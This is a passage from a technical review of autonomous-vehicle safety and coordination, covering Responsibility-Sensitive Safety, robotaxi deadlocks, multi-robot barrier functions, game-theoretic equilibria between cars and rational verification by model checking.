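The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of driving. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², about 14 metres would be enough.

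When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a *proper response*, which means that after the response time it brakes at b_gentle or harder until the distance is safe again. The proof is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance, a collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe, and the proper response then prevents a collision until the distance is safe or the rear car has stopped.

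Cars side by side may be safe even though they are less than 43 metres apart lengthways. RSS therefore also defines a minimum sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too small. A car drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and one that has come too close to the car in front must brake. A car can check each of its neighbours separately and follow the strictest limit.

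### Not causing a collision

If every car makes its proper response, no cars collide, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". This guarantee is conditional, like the theorem for *Rules of the Road*. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the proof requires all traffic participants to satisfy certain constraints, not just the car that uses RSS.

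An RSS car can still be in a collision when others don't comply. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and a selfish driver cuts in 15 metres ahead of the RSS car and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the RSS car keeps its speed for 0.5 seconds and then also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 35 metres, 5 metres behind the other car. Braking at only 4 m/s² would cause a crash. The fifth rule covers this case by requiring the car to do more than its basic response if that would prevent a collision. If the other driver cuts in only 8 metres ahead, even braking at 8 m/s² isn't enough. The cars collide unless the RSS car can swerve safely, and the driver who cut in is responsible.

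A car has even less protection from behind. If the driver behind follows at 20 metres instead of 43 to save time, the car in front can obey every rule and still be hit when it has to brake. Under RSS, the driver behind is at fault, but the car in front can't make that driver keep the distance.

### Criticisms of RSS

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the distance formula can miss collisions during braking. The formula compares where the cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either has stopped.

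Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 35 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by half a metre before the rear car brakes, and by another half a metre before it slows to the front car's speed. If the cars start less than 1 metre apart, they collide. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

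They also argue that nobody knows the true values for the formula. Brakes wear out, slopes and bends reduce braking, and the front car may have better tyres than expected. If the front car in the 43-metre example can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 48 metres. Choosing extreme values for safety soon makes the distance impractical. If the rear car can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice but must assume the front car can still brake at 8, the minimum rises to about 216 metres.

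Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own limits and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right category. This is a good way to shorten the gaps between cars on dry roads, but a car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac would still follow too closely.

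Another objection is that a car can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the sensors miss the car ahead, RSS can't guarantee even its first rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the RSS rules cover driving decisions, and that sensing needs its own safeguards. They propose redundant sensing systems and aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving. The theorem about driving decisions therefore still holds, but a claim that the whole car is safe also needs evidence about its sensors.

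### RSS in recent research

Mobileye was already using RSS in its test fleet in 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues, and researchers still build on it. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted. It relaxes RSS's distances because they are intentionally conservative and would rule out many difficult situations that a car could still escape.

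Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, apply RSS to cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. Waiting for the server lengthens the response time, so the car needs more distance. They add a "guarded" state, in which the distance is too short for the remote response time but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer.

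In the 43-metre example, suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds using its own computer and in 1 second through the server, and needs 0.1 seconds to switch. It can use the server freely when it is more than about 63 metres behind the car in front. Between 47 and 63 metres, it keeps using the server but prepares to switch. Below 47 metres, it switches to its own computer and makes its proper response. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real car. They report that it was safer than existing methods, although they expect the car to spend less time using the server.

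## Do cautious vehicles get stuck or exploited?

A car that keeps its distance whatever the others intend may avoid every collision but make no progress. It can stop and find no safe way to start again, or repeatedly lose its turn to drivers who know it will give way.

### The Austin standoffs

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis from rival companies blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Waymo and an Amazon-owned Zoox met head-on between two rows of parked cars, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up with them. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and then went back and forth without ending the deadlock.

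快科技 blames the software, since each company's cars run their own algorithms and can't negotiate with other brands. That is plausible, but a video can't show what the cars' programs calculated or whether remote staff had stepped in. Neither report includes a statement from any of the three companies.

A similar case followed in early November. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reproduces photographs by a Cybercab passenger, Chase Dowling. They show one Waymo nose to nose with the Cybercab and another close behind it. Dowling says the first Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane. If so, a driving error probably caused the blockage, and the Cybercab couldn't reverse out because of the car behind. This article also has no company comment.

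Vehicles can end up in a standoff even when they aren't rivals. In December 2025, three Waymos stopped on a dead-end street in San Francisco and stayed there until an employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*. The same company operated all three, so none had anything to gain by holding up the others.

### Two causes of deadlock

In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace such deadlocks to two causes. One is that vehicles that are each ready to accept a workable outcome may pick different ones. Suppose two cars meet next to a passing place on a single-lane road, where either can pull in and let the other through. If each is programmed to prefer that the other pull in, both wait.

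The other cause is symmetry. If A and B run the same program and receive the same inputs, the cars take the same action, so both wait or both head for the passing place. This can happen without any conflict of interest, even if one person owns both cars and cares only about their total delay. Making the cars more considerate wouldn't help, because two considerate cars can wait for each other indefinitely.

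The cars need some difference between them that both recognise to break the tie. "Give way to the right" doesn't provide one when two cars meet head-on. *Rules of the Road* and the Claim protocol fall back on identity numbers, but that requires a shared radio protocol. Austin can't impose one because in 2017 Texas banned cities from regulating autonomous vehicles (Texas Tribune, 2026).

### Deadlock under barrier functions

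Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink, can cause deadlock even between robots that differ. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove this for two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal behind the other. Their safety condition limits each robot's speed towards the other to

s = γ(D² − Dₛ²) / 4D

where D is the distance between the robots, Dₛ is the minimum safe distance and γ is a positive constant. Suppose Dₛ is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second. At 3 metres apart, each robot may approach at 0.67 m/s, at 2 metres at 0.38 m/s, and at 1 metre not at all.

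Making one robot more aggressive raises its target speed but not this limit, so the robots still stop. They don't steer around each other either, because the controller picks the permitted velocity closest to the planned one. If the plan points straight at the other robot, the closest permitted velocity has the same direction but a lower speed. The deadlock is a direct result of the safety guarantee, since the robots stop at the point where going further would be unsafe.

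*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) warns that using random nudges to free deadlocked robots can violate safety, and that the robots may fall back into deadlock. It instead has them rotate around each other at a constant distance before they head for their goals. Grover and colleagues used small wheeled robots to test a procedure for leaving deadlock. Such a procedure still depends on the other robots doing their part.

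*LIVEPOINT* (2025) acts earlier, by detecting when two robots are about to reach a crossing point together and changing speed. Suppose both robots are 1 metre long, 4 metres from the point and moving at the same speed. For one to clear the point before the other arrives, it must cover 5 metres while the other covers 4, so it has to go 25% faster. If both slow down by the same amount, they still arrive at the same time.

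A central controller can decide which robot slows down. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, design one for robots in warehouse corridors. It chooses all the robots' accelerations together by minimising a cost, which for two robots includes

(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ + uₘ(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the robots' accelerations, and uₘ is the hardest possible braking (a negative number). The designer sets q₁₂ and q₂₁ to indicate which robot should yield. With q₁₂ = 0, q₂₁ = 0.5 and uₘ = −2, the second term is u₁ − u₂. This makes the cost lower when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to yield.

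Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on these numbers, and on the robots' ordinary driving, that rule out deadlock. This approach suits a warehouse with one owner. On a public road, somebody would have to choose the numbers, and every company would want its competitors' cars to yield.

### Letting the roles emerge

Qi and colleagues try to do without a controller, messages or fixed priorities. In their method, a car keeps both outcomes open and lets the encounter decide between them. Their simplest example has two identical robots and two charging bays, one on the left and one on the right. Each robot stores a number z, its "opinion", and goes left if z is zero or positive and right if z is negative. Robot 1's opinion changes at the rate

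ż₁ = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂))

and robot 2's formula is the same with the labels swapped. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion.

If both opinions are zero, they stay there, but this equilibrium is unstable. A small difference between them grows roughly as e¹⁵ᵗ while it remains small, so a difference of 0.001 becomes 0.1 in about 0.3 units of time. The opinions end up near 1 and −1, and the robots go to different bays. If the opinions start exactly equal, they remain equal and both robots go to the same bay. The method therefore relies on a small initial difference, which real sensors will almost always provide.

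Robots that can't communicate estimate each other's opinions from motion. A car that turns towards the passing place, for example, is probably going to yield.

Qi and colleagues tested this in simulation with two cars in a narrow corridor. Under plan A, one car pulls aside, and under plan B the other does. A third strategy gives priority to whichever car is nearer the bottleneck. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which each pairing succeeded.

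| Car 1's strategy | Car 2: plan A | Car 2: plan B | Car 2: nearer car first | Car 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Plan B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Nearer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One zero comes from a pairing in which both cars try to go first, and the other from a pairing in which both try to pull aside. The "nearer car first" rule failed in 24 of 100 runs in which both cars used it. When the distances were almost equal, noise and delay could lead the cars to different conclusions about which was nearer.

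In another test, two robot arms had to sort cubes across a shared table. They succeeded in 3 of 20 trials without coordination, in 11 when one arm always had priority, and in all 20 with opinions. Fixed priority did badly partly because the second arm kept waiting for the first even when the first was stuck.

A hundred clean runs can't exclude a failure rate of a few per cent, but Qi and colleagues also prove that the method works under stated assumptions. Both agents must share an understanding of which joint outcomes are acceptable, and each must be willing to take part in one of them. The proof covers two agents choosing between two options. Ten simulated cars also reached their goals without collision or deadlock, but the study assumed that each car met only one other at a time, which excludes cases like the October standoff between three cars.

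### Taking advantage of a car that yields

In the corridor test, a car committed to going first always did so when it met an opinion-guided car. This counts as a success because the cars get past each other. But if one company programmed all its cars to insist on going first, they would do so whenever they met an opinion-guided car and would get stuck only when they met each other. As in the game of chicken, insisting is the better strategy as long as enough others give way.

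A car that always insists on going first still satisfies the proof's assumptions, because "I go and you wait" is an acceptable outcome. The opinion formula allows for such a preference through a bias term. In a simulated motorway merge, the opinion-guided car took the opposite role to the one the other car's bias favoured. A manufacturer could therefore increase its cars' bias towards going first and still claim to use the same method as everyone else. The method guarantees that someone yields, but not that turns are shared fairly.

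Pedestrians and human drivers could use the same tactic. Stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver may be looking elsewhere or decide not to stop. If people are confident that an automated car will always brake, they can step out and save a few seconds at almost no risk, so more reliable braking gives them more reason to do it.

This argument holds only if people recognise the car as automated, trust its sensors to detect them, and leave it room to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres, so it will hit someone who steps out 15 metres ahead and stays there, however cautious its program.

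An incident in Austin shows how easily people can block such a car. Motor1 reports that a group surrounded a Waymo and tried to force their way in, and the confrontation lasted nearly 20 minutes. But they weren't trying to cross a road sooner, and one incident can't show how often this happens. A stronger test would compare how often people cut in front of recognisable automated cars and ordinary cars on the same road. The mine simulation described earlier can't show whether yielding encourages people to push in, because it fixed the human driver's behaviour in advance.

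How much a cautious car loses also depends on the situation. The car in the earlier example needed a 43-metre gap at 20 m/s under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If a driver pulls into that gap in a 5-metre car, 15 metres behind the car in front, the cautious car must drop back 20 metres to restore its 43 metres, which delays it by one second. Thirty such cut-ins would delay it by half a minute.

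A cautious driver loses much more time when waiting to enter a busy road. If cars pass at random, one every 2 seconds on average, a driver who needs a 4-second gap waits about 9 seconds on average, and one who insists on a 6-second gap waits about 32 seconds. The wait could be much longer if passing drivers leave smaller gaps because they know the waiting car won't push in.

### When delay becomes danger

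Two cars that stand nose to nose for an hour satisfy the requirement that "the cars never collide." Their deadlock is a failure of liveness, but a patient may die if it holds up an ambulance behind them.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo making a U-turn in Austin stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer had to scan a code on the car to contact Waymo staff. The blockage lasted about a minute, and local emergency officials told Axios that it didn't affect the overall response (*Scoop*, 2026).

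A case in Dallas may have been more serious. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes a Waymo that obstructed responders for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. A remote dispatcher added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification. The summary doesn't establish that the delay caused any deaths.

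Neither car was deadlocked with a rival, but both cases matter for the safety proofs because those proofs treat stopping as a backup that is always available. Stopping keeps a car from hitting anything in front of it, but it can also block the road and harm people the proof leaves out.

Sudden braking can also pass the danger to someone else. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a cautious car travelling at 20 m/s, and it brakes at 8 m/s². The driver 20 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 30 metres in that time, then brakes equally hard and hits the cautious car at about 45 km/h. The driver was following too closely, but the pedestrian also helped cause the crash by stepping out, confident that the first car would stop.

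Delay also gives owners a reason to weaken the margins. In Jankovic and Santillo's simulations, the extra margin that stopped collisions also led to more gridlock. A company whose cars keep getting stuck could reduce the margin, and passengers would notice the shorter journeys long before anyone noticed the added risk.

On the motorway, the company could shorten the 43-metre gap to 14 metres by assuming that its car will always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4. Fewer drivers would then cut in. But if the car in front braked at 10 m/s², the company's car would need a gap of about 19 metres, so it would be 5 metres too close to stop in time.

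## Is a collision ruled out when every agent plays its best response?

A company's best response to how everyone else drives may be to shorten its cars' following distance from 43 metres to 14. If every company is playing its best response, none can gain by changing its own choice alone, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Whether cars can still crash in that equilibrium depends on how the game represents a crash. The game can attach a very large penalty to crashes, which players may still risk, or its rules can exclude them.

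### A crash as a cost

In the game of chicken, a crash lowers both players' payoffs. Cars A and B meet at a crossing, and each either goes or yields. The table lists A's payoff before B's, and C is a large positive number.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −C, −C | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

As in the earlier game between A and B, either car going while the other yields is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each car chooses at random.

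Suppose B goes with probability p. A then expects:

- −Cp + (1 − p) from going
- −(1 − p) from yielding

A is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, since otherwise it would always pick the better one. Setting them equal gives 2(1 − p) = Cp, so p = 2/(C + 2). The game is symmetric, so A goes with the same probability.

If C is 998, each car goes with probability 0.002. Both go and crash in about 4 of every million encounters. Both yield in 99.6% of encounters, and one goes while the other yields in only 0.4%. Each car's average payoff is about −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always yielding to a car that always goes.

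Raising C to 9,998 reduces crashes to 4 in 100 million, but no finite C eliminates them. The random equilibrium exists only because going carries some risk. If p were zero, B would always yield, and A's best response would be to go every time.

These figures also understate the danger, because two cars that both yield are still at the crossing and must decide again. Suppose each car loses another 1 for every round of waiting, and the game then restarts. A similar calculation gives each car a probability p = 1/√(C + 1) of going in each round. With C at 998, p is 3.2%, and about 1.6% of encounters eventually end in a crash. Cars take more risk in this version because yielding can lead to a long standoff.

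*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) finds an equilibrium in which a cyclist and a human driver each choose at random whether to go. The cyclist rides on with probability 14/221 and the driver goes with probability 7/261, so both go in about 17 of every 10,000 encounters. If the vehicle is an automated car that always stops, the cyclist always rides on. Collisions therefore fell as the simulated share of automated cars rose, but those cars had to give way every time.

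An automated vehicle could discourage pedestrians from always pushing in by sometimes refusing to yield, which leaves them some risk of a collision. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that plays a series of chicken games with a pedestrian as they approach each other. In each game, both choose to move fast or slowly. The chance of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer, so the vehicle is never certain to yield.

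In the test, 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and a passenger could cut its power. It hit nobody, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians in those cases said they were testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

The model fitted people's behaviour best when it treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second delay. This is weak evidence about behaviour on real roads, because the participants knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it.

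### A crash as a shared constraint

A game can instead forbid plans that collide. Let xᵢ be car i's plan, x₋ᵢ the other cars' plans and cᵢ car i's cost. Let Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the set of plans that car i can carry out without hitting anyone, given what the others plan to do. A set of plans x* is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if each car's plan belongs to its own set and

cᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≤ cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every xᵢ in Xᵢ(x₋ᵢ*).

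In a generalized Nash equilibrium, no car can do better by switching alone to another plan that avoids a collision. Every such equilibrium is collision-free because the cars aren't allowed to choose plans that collide. In the game of chicken, this constraint rules out the outcome in which both cars go. "A first" and "B first" remain equilibria, but the equilibrium in which the cars choose at random disappears because both would sometimes go.

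The constraint also removes equilibria in which the cars are certain to crash. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) gives an example with two race cars that can each take three paths. A collision scores −1 and leaving the track scores −10. In one equilibrium the cars collide, and neither can do better by changing only its own path, because each of its other paths also leads to a collision or off the track. If both changed paths, they would score 0.87 and 0.89. Liniger and Lygeros prove that whenever a safe pair of paths exists, the game has a safe equilibrium in which both cars score higher than in any equilibrium with a crash.

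A shared constraint doesn't protect a car that has no safe plan left. If car B enters the crossing when car A is too close to stop or swerve, A has no plan that satisfies the constraint. Cars therefore still need to keep a backup plan available, as in *Rules of the Road*.

### When cars act on different equilibria

An equilibrium describes what all the cars do, but each car controls only its own actions. If car A follows the "A first" equilibrium and car B follows "B first", both go and they crash, even though each plays its best response in a safe equilibrium. In the corridor test by Qi and colleagues, cars committed to different plans failed because of the same mismatch.

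Liniger and Lygeros give a racing example with payoffs based on how far each car gets. The payoff table lists the front car's payoff first and omits paths that leave the track.

| | Rear car goes left | Rear car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Front car goes left** | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| **Front car goes straight** | 0.88, 0.81 | −1, −1 |

In each of the two equilibria, one car goes left and the other goes straight. Each car prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight, but only by 0.05. If each assumes that its preferred equilibrium will happen, both go straight and collide.

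Agents can collide even when their interests don't conflict. According to *MultiNash-PF* (2024), two vehicles approaching each other head-on have two equilibria: both move to their right, or both move to their left. The vehicles may have no preference between the two, but they collide if one moves to its right and the other to its left.

The number of equilibria also grows quickly with the number of agents. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) found two equilibria when two agents crossed paths and eight when three did. Six of the eight corresponded to the six orders in which the agents could cross. In the other two, all three agents moved round one another, clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other.

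The simplest remedy is a common rule for choosing an equilibrium. Liniger and Lygeros choose the one the front car prefers. This adds no computation, but both cars must use the same rule and agree on which is in front. In the corridor test, "nearer car first" sometimes failed because the cars disagreed on which was nearer.

A shared signal can also coordinate the cars. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, call the resulting behaviour a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by ignoring its signal if the others follow theirs. The coin-tossing mediator described earlier produces one. In chicken, a car told to go gets 1 by obeying and −1 by yielding, while a car told to yield gets 0 by obeying and −C by going. Each car averages ½, and they never crash. But independent random choices can also be a correlated equilibrium, so the designer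 must make sure the signal never tells both cars to go.

If agents have more time, they can bargain. In *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025), aircraft must agree on an order for passing a waypoint. They take turns naming the order they prefer and offering the others a payment if it is chosen. The offers build up until everyone accepts the same order, which the paper proves will happen within a known number of steps. The proof assumes that each aircraft always names the order that would currently benefit it most, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that holds out for better offers.

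Without signals or payments, a robot can try to work out which equilibrium the others are using. In Peters and colleagues' method, the robot calculates many possible equilibria, compares each with how people are moving, and follows the one that fits best. In 100 simulated encounters between one robot and two people, all three had lower costs than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random.

The robot was supposed to replan every 0.1 seconds. It kept up with three agents, but with five, an average planning step took 3.2 seconds. The simulated people had also already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves, and the robot knew their objectives.

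### Wrong guesses about objectives

To calculate an equilibrium, a car needs to know what the others want. In the corridor test, each car knew the other's destination, and both used the same formula for weighing delay against collisions. On a real road, A might wrongly believe that B is in no hurry, calculate that B will yield, and drive into B's path, following a plan that would be safe if A were right about B.

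A car could estimate the other drivers' payoffs from their behaviour. In the random equilibrium of chicken, each driver goes with probability p = 2/(C + 2), where C is the loss from a collision, so C = 2/p − 2. If drivers go in 1% of encounters, C is 198. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues develop more general methods for estimating payoffs and apply them to simulated traffic at a crossing without signals.

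Such estimates depend on how the drivers coordinate. Drivers who follow a reliable signal never go at the same time, whether the loss from a crash, C, is 10 or 10 million, so their choices provide almost no information about C. A formula based on independent choices would give a precise but meaningless estimate.

### Potential games and taking turns

One way to find an equilibrium is *iterated best response*, in which cars repeatedly change their plans to suit the others' latest plans. This can go wrong if all the cars change at once. When A and B are both waiting, each car's best response is to go, so both go and crash. Liniger and Lygeros note that in their racing example, cars updating this way would alternate between both going left and colliding.

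If two drivers have both just waited, they are more likely to collide the more reliably each plays its best response. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues model drivers who choose each option with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's payoff given the other driver's last action, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With the chicken payoffs and λ = 1, two waiting drivers each go with probability 88%, so both go 78% of the time. As λ rises, the probability that both go approaches 100%.

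If cars take turns to update their plans instead, and consider only plans that avoid the others' current ones, every revised set of plans is collision-free. The remaining question is whether the updates ever stop. They do in a *potential game* with a finite number of plans, if cars switch only when they gain. In such a game, a single function Φ tracks every car's incentives. Whenever one car changes its plan, Φ changes by exactly as much as that car's own cost:

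Jᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Φ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Here Jᵢ is car i's cost and xᵢ′ is its new plan. Each improvement lowers Φ, so the cars can't return to an earlier set of plans. When no car can lower Φ any further, they have reached an equilibrium.

If each car's cost depends only on its own plan, Φ can be the total cost. Suppose waiting costs A 3 euros and B 1 euro, and both currently plan to wait, so Φ is 4. If A updates first, it goes, Φ falls to 1, and B can't go without a collision. If B updates first, it goes, Φ falls to 3, and A has to wait. Both outcomes are safe equilibria, but the second costs 2 euros more. The order of updates determines which car goes first, so each company would want its own cars to update first.

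### Three tests from 2026

*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses iterated best response to plan motorway driving. On each car's turn, the method finds the safe gaps in each lane over the next few seconds, links the gaps the car can reach, and searches for the best-scoring route through them.

In one simulation, two cars in a lane that was ending had to merge into traffic with four others. The cars' plans stopped changing after two rounds of updates, and there were no collisions. But planning about 9 seconds of driving took 297 seconds on a laptop, which is far too slow for use on the road. In 100 random scenarios with four cars, Φ fell with each round, as expected from the theory.

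The method approximates each best response. Käfer and colleagues prove that if the error in each response never exceeds a fixed amount, in the long run no car could gain more than that amount by switching. They don't prove that such a limit exists, although the errors in their simulations were very small.

Their potential function also requires that no car benefits from hindering another. Rival taxi companies might benefit from hindering each other's cars, as racing drivers do. When Liniger and Lygeros added a reward for staying in front, the leading car could do best by taking a slower path that blocked the car behind.

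Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested an automated Renault Zoé on a closed track at Versailles-Satory in France. At a four-way crossing without signals, it met a human-driven car coming from the opposite direction, and both cars turned left.

For each pair of plans, one per car, the Zoé's computer estimates how much each driver could gain by switching to another plan. It searches for a pair where the total gain is zero. With 160 possible plans per car, the search took an average of 48.5 milliseconds over 100 runs, which is fast enough for driving.

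The paper reports two encounters. In one, the human driver left the shared part of the crossing after about 5.9 seconds, and the Zoé crossed at about 6.8 seconds without having stopped. In the other, the Zoé went first while the human-driven car was still far away, so there was little conflict to resolve. These encounters show that the method can run on a real car, but two successes are almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

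The computer also checks only a random sample of alternative plans, so it may miss a profitable switch. And it assumes the human driver weighs safety, comfort and travel time in the same general way as the Zoé. A driver with other priorities might not follow the plan the computer calculated for them.

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential game to coordinate automated cars around human drivers. The system chooses actions that maximise a combined score for all the cars, giving more weight to cars with a greater effect on the others. It updates its estimate of each human driver's priorities by comparing predicted and actual behaviour.

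Fang and colleagues argue that aiming for the single best equilibrium prevents deadlock and collisions, but there may not be a single best one. If waiting is equally bad for cars A and B, "A first" and "B first" tie, and the cars still need a way to choose between them.

The simulations covered a crossing without signals, with 100 trials for each share of automated cars and about eight cars per trial. A trial succeeded if no cars collided and all of them cleared the crossing within 40 seconds.

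| Share of automated cars | Trials with a collision | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1% | 93% |
| 50% | 1% | 93% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 97% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 99% |

With the smallest share of automated cars, the six other methods tested had collisions in 5% to 23% of trials. Still, a 1% collision rate would be unacceptable on a real road.

One simulation shows how a wrong guess about a driver can cause a crash. With the updates off, the system expected a human driver to slow down and let an automated car keep going at 10 m/s. The driver accelerated instead, and the cars collided. With the same starting positions and the updates on, the system recognised that the driver was in a hurry and slowed the automated cars. This prevented the crash, but it also means drivers can get priority by appearing aggressive.

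The field tests combined two or three real automated cars with simulated human-driven ones, and safety drivers could take over at any time. In a comparison test, two automated cars running a start-up's software got stuck at a crossing with a human-driven car. The human driver eventually left, but the automated cars didn't move until their safety drivers intervened. Fang and colleagues' system cleared a busier crossing without a deadlock. Fang and colleagues describe individual encounters but don't report a failure rate.

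The system assumes that it receives every car's position and speed by radio without error, so a misreport could lead it to choose an unsafe action. To save time, its solver also replaces the rule against collisions, which made every equilibrium safe, with a penalty in the combined score. Collisions are therefore again penalized rather than ruled out.

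## Can a computer check that a protocol stays safe among self-interested agents?

Cai and colleagues proved their safety theorem by hand, but a computer can do similar work through *model checking*. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with steps between them and writes the desired property in temporal logic. A program then checks whether every possible run satisfies the property. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G p means that p is true at every step from now on, F p means that p is true at some step, and X p means that p is true at the next step. For example, "the cars never crash" is written G ¬crash, where ¬ means "not".

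Ordinary model checking doesn't account for agents' motives. If the model lets cars break the rules, the check covers runs in which a driver rams another car for no reason, so it will almost always find a crash. Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed *rational verification*, which checks only the runs that can occur when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium.

### Safe in some equilibrium, or in all

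Each agent in rational verification has a goal, which is also a temporal logic formula. The agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. Its strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on chance. For a property φ, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, define two questions:

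- E-Nash: does φ hold in the run that at least one Nash equilibrium produces?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in the runs that all Nash equilibria produce?

Suppose cars A and B reach a crossing together. Each can go at once or yield, which means it waits until the other has crossed and then goes. The table shows the equilibria for two possible goals. Hurried cars must be across after one step (X across), while patient cars only need to get across eventually (F across).

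| A | B | Result | Equilibrium for hurried cars? | Equilibrium for patient cars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | Crash | Yes | No |
| Goes | Yields | A crosses, then B | Yes | Yes |
| Yields | Goes | B crosses, then A | Yes | Yes |
| Yields | Yields | Both wait forever | No | No |

The property G ¬crash fails ordinary model checking because both cars might go. For hurried cars, it holds in two equilibria and fails in the third, so the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no. The crash is an equilibrium because a car that yields instead will be late, and being late is no better than crashing under its goal. Patient cars gain by yielding, so all their equilibria are safe.

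With a graded payoff, the hurried cars no longer crash. In a *mean-payoff* game, each state has a score and each agent wants the highest long-run average. Suppose a car scores 2 per step after crossing on time, 1 per step after crossing late, and 0 while waiting or after a crash. A car heading for a crash can then raise its average from 0 to 1 by yielding and crossing late.

Even if the answer to A-Nash is yes, safety isn't guaranteed, because cars that follow different equilibria can still crash. The check also leaves out randomized strategies, such as those in the mixed equilibrium of the game of chicken.

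### How the check works

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) to answer these questions. It works in five steps:

1. Turn each agent's goal into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether a run is meeting the goal, and combine the automata with the model.
2. Choose a set of agents to be the winners, who meet their goals. The rest are losers.
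3. For each loser, find the states from which the other agents, acting together, could stop it from ever meeting its goal.
4. Look for a run that satisfies φ and the winners' goals, and on which no loser could escape from those states by changing its own action.
5. Repeat for every possible set of winners.

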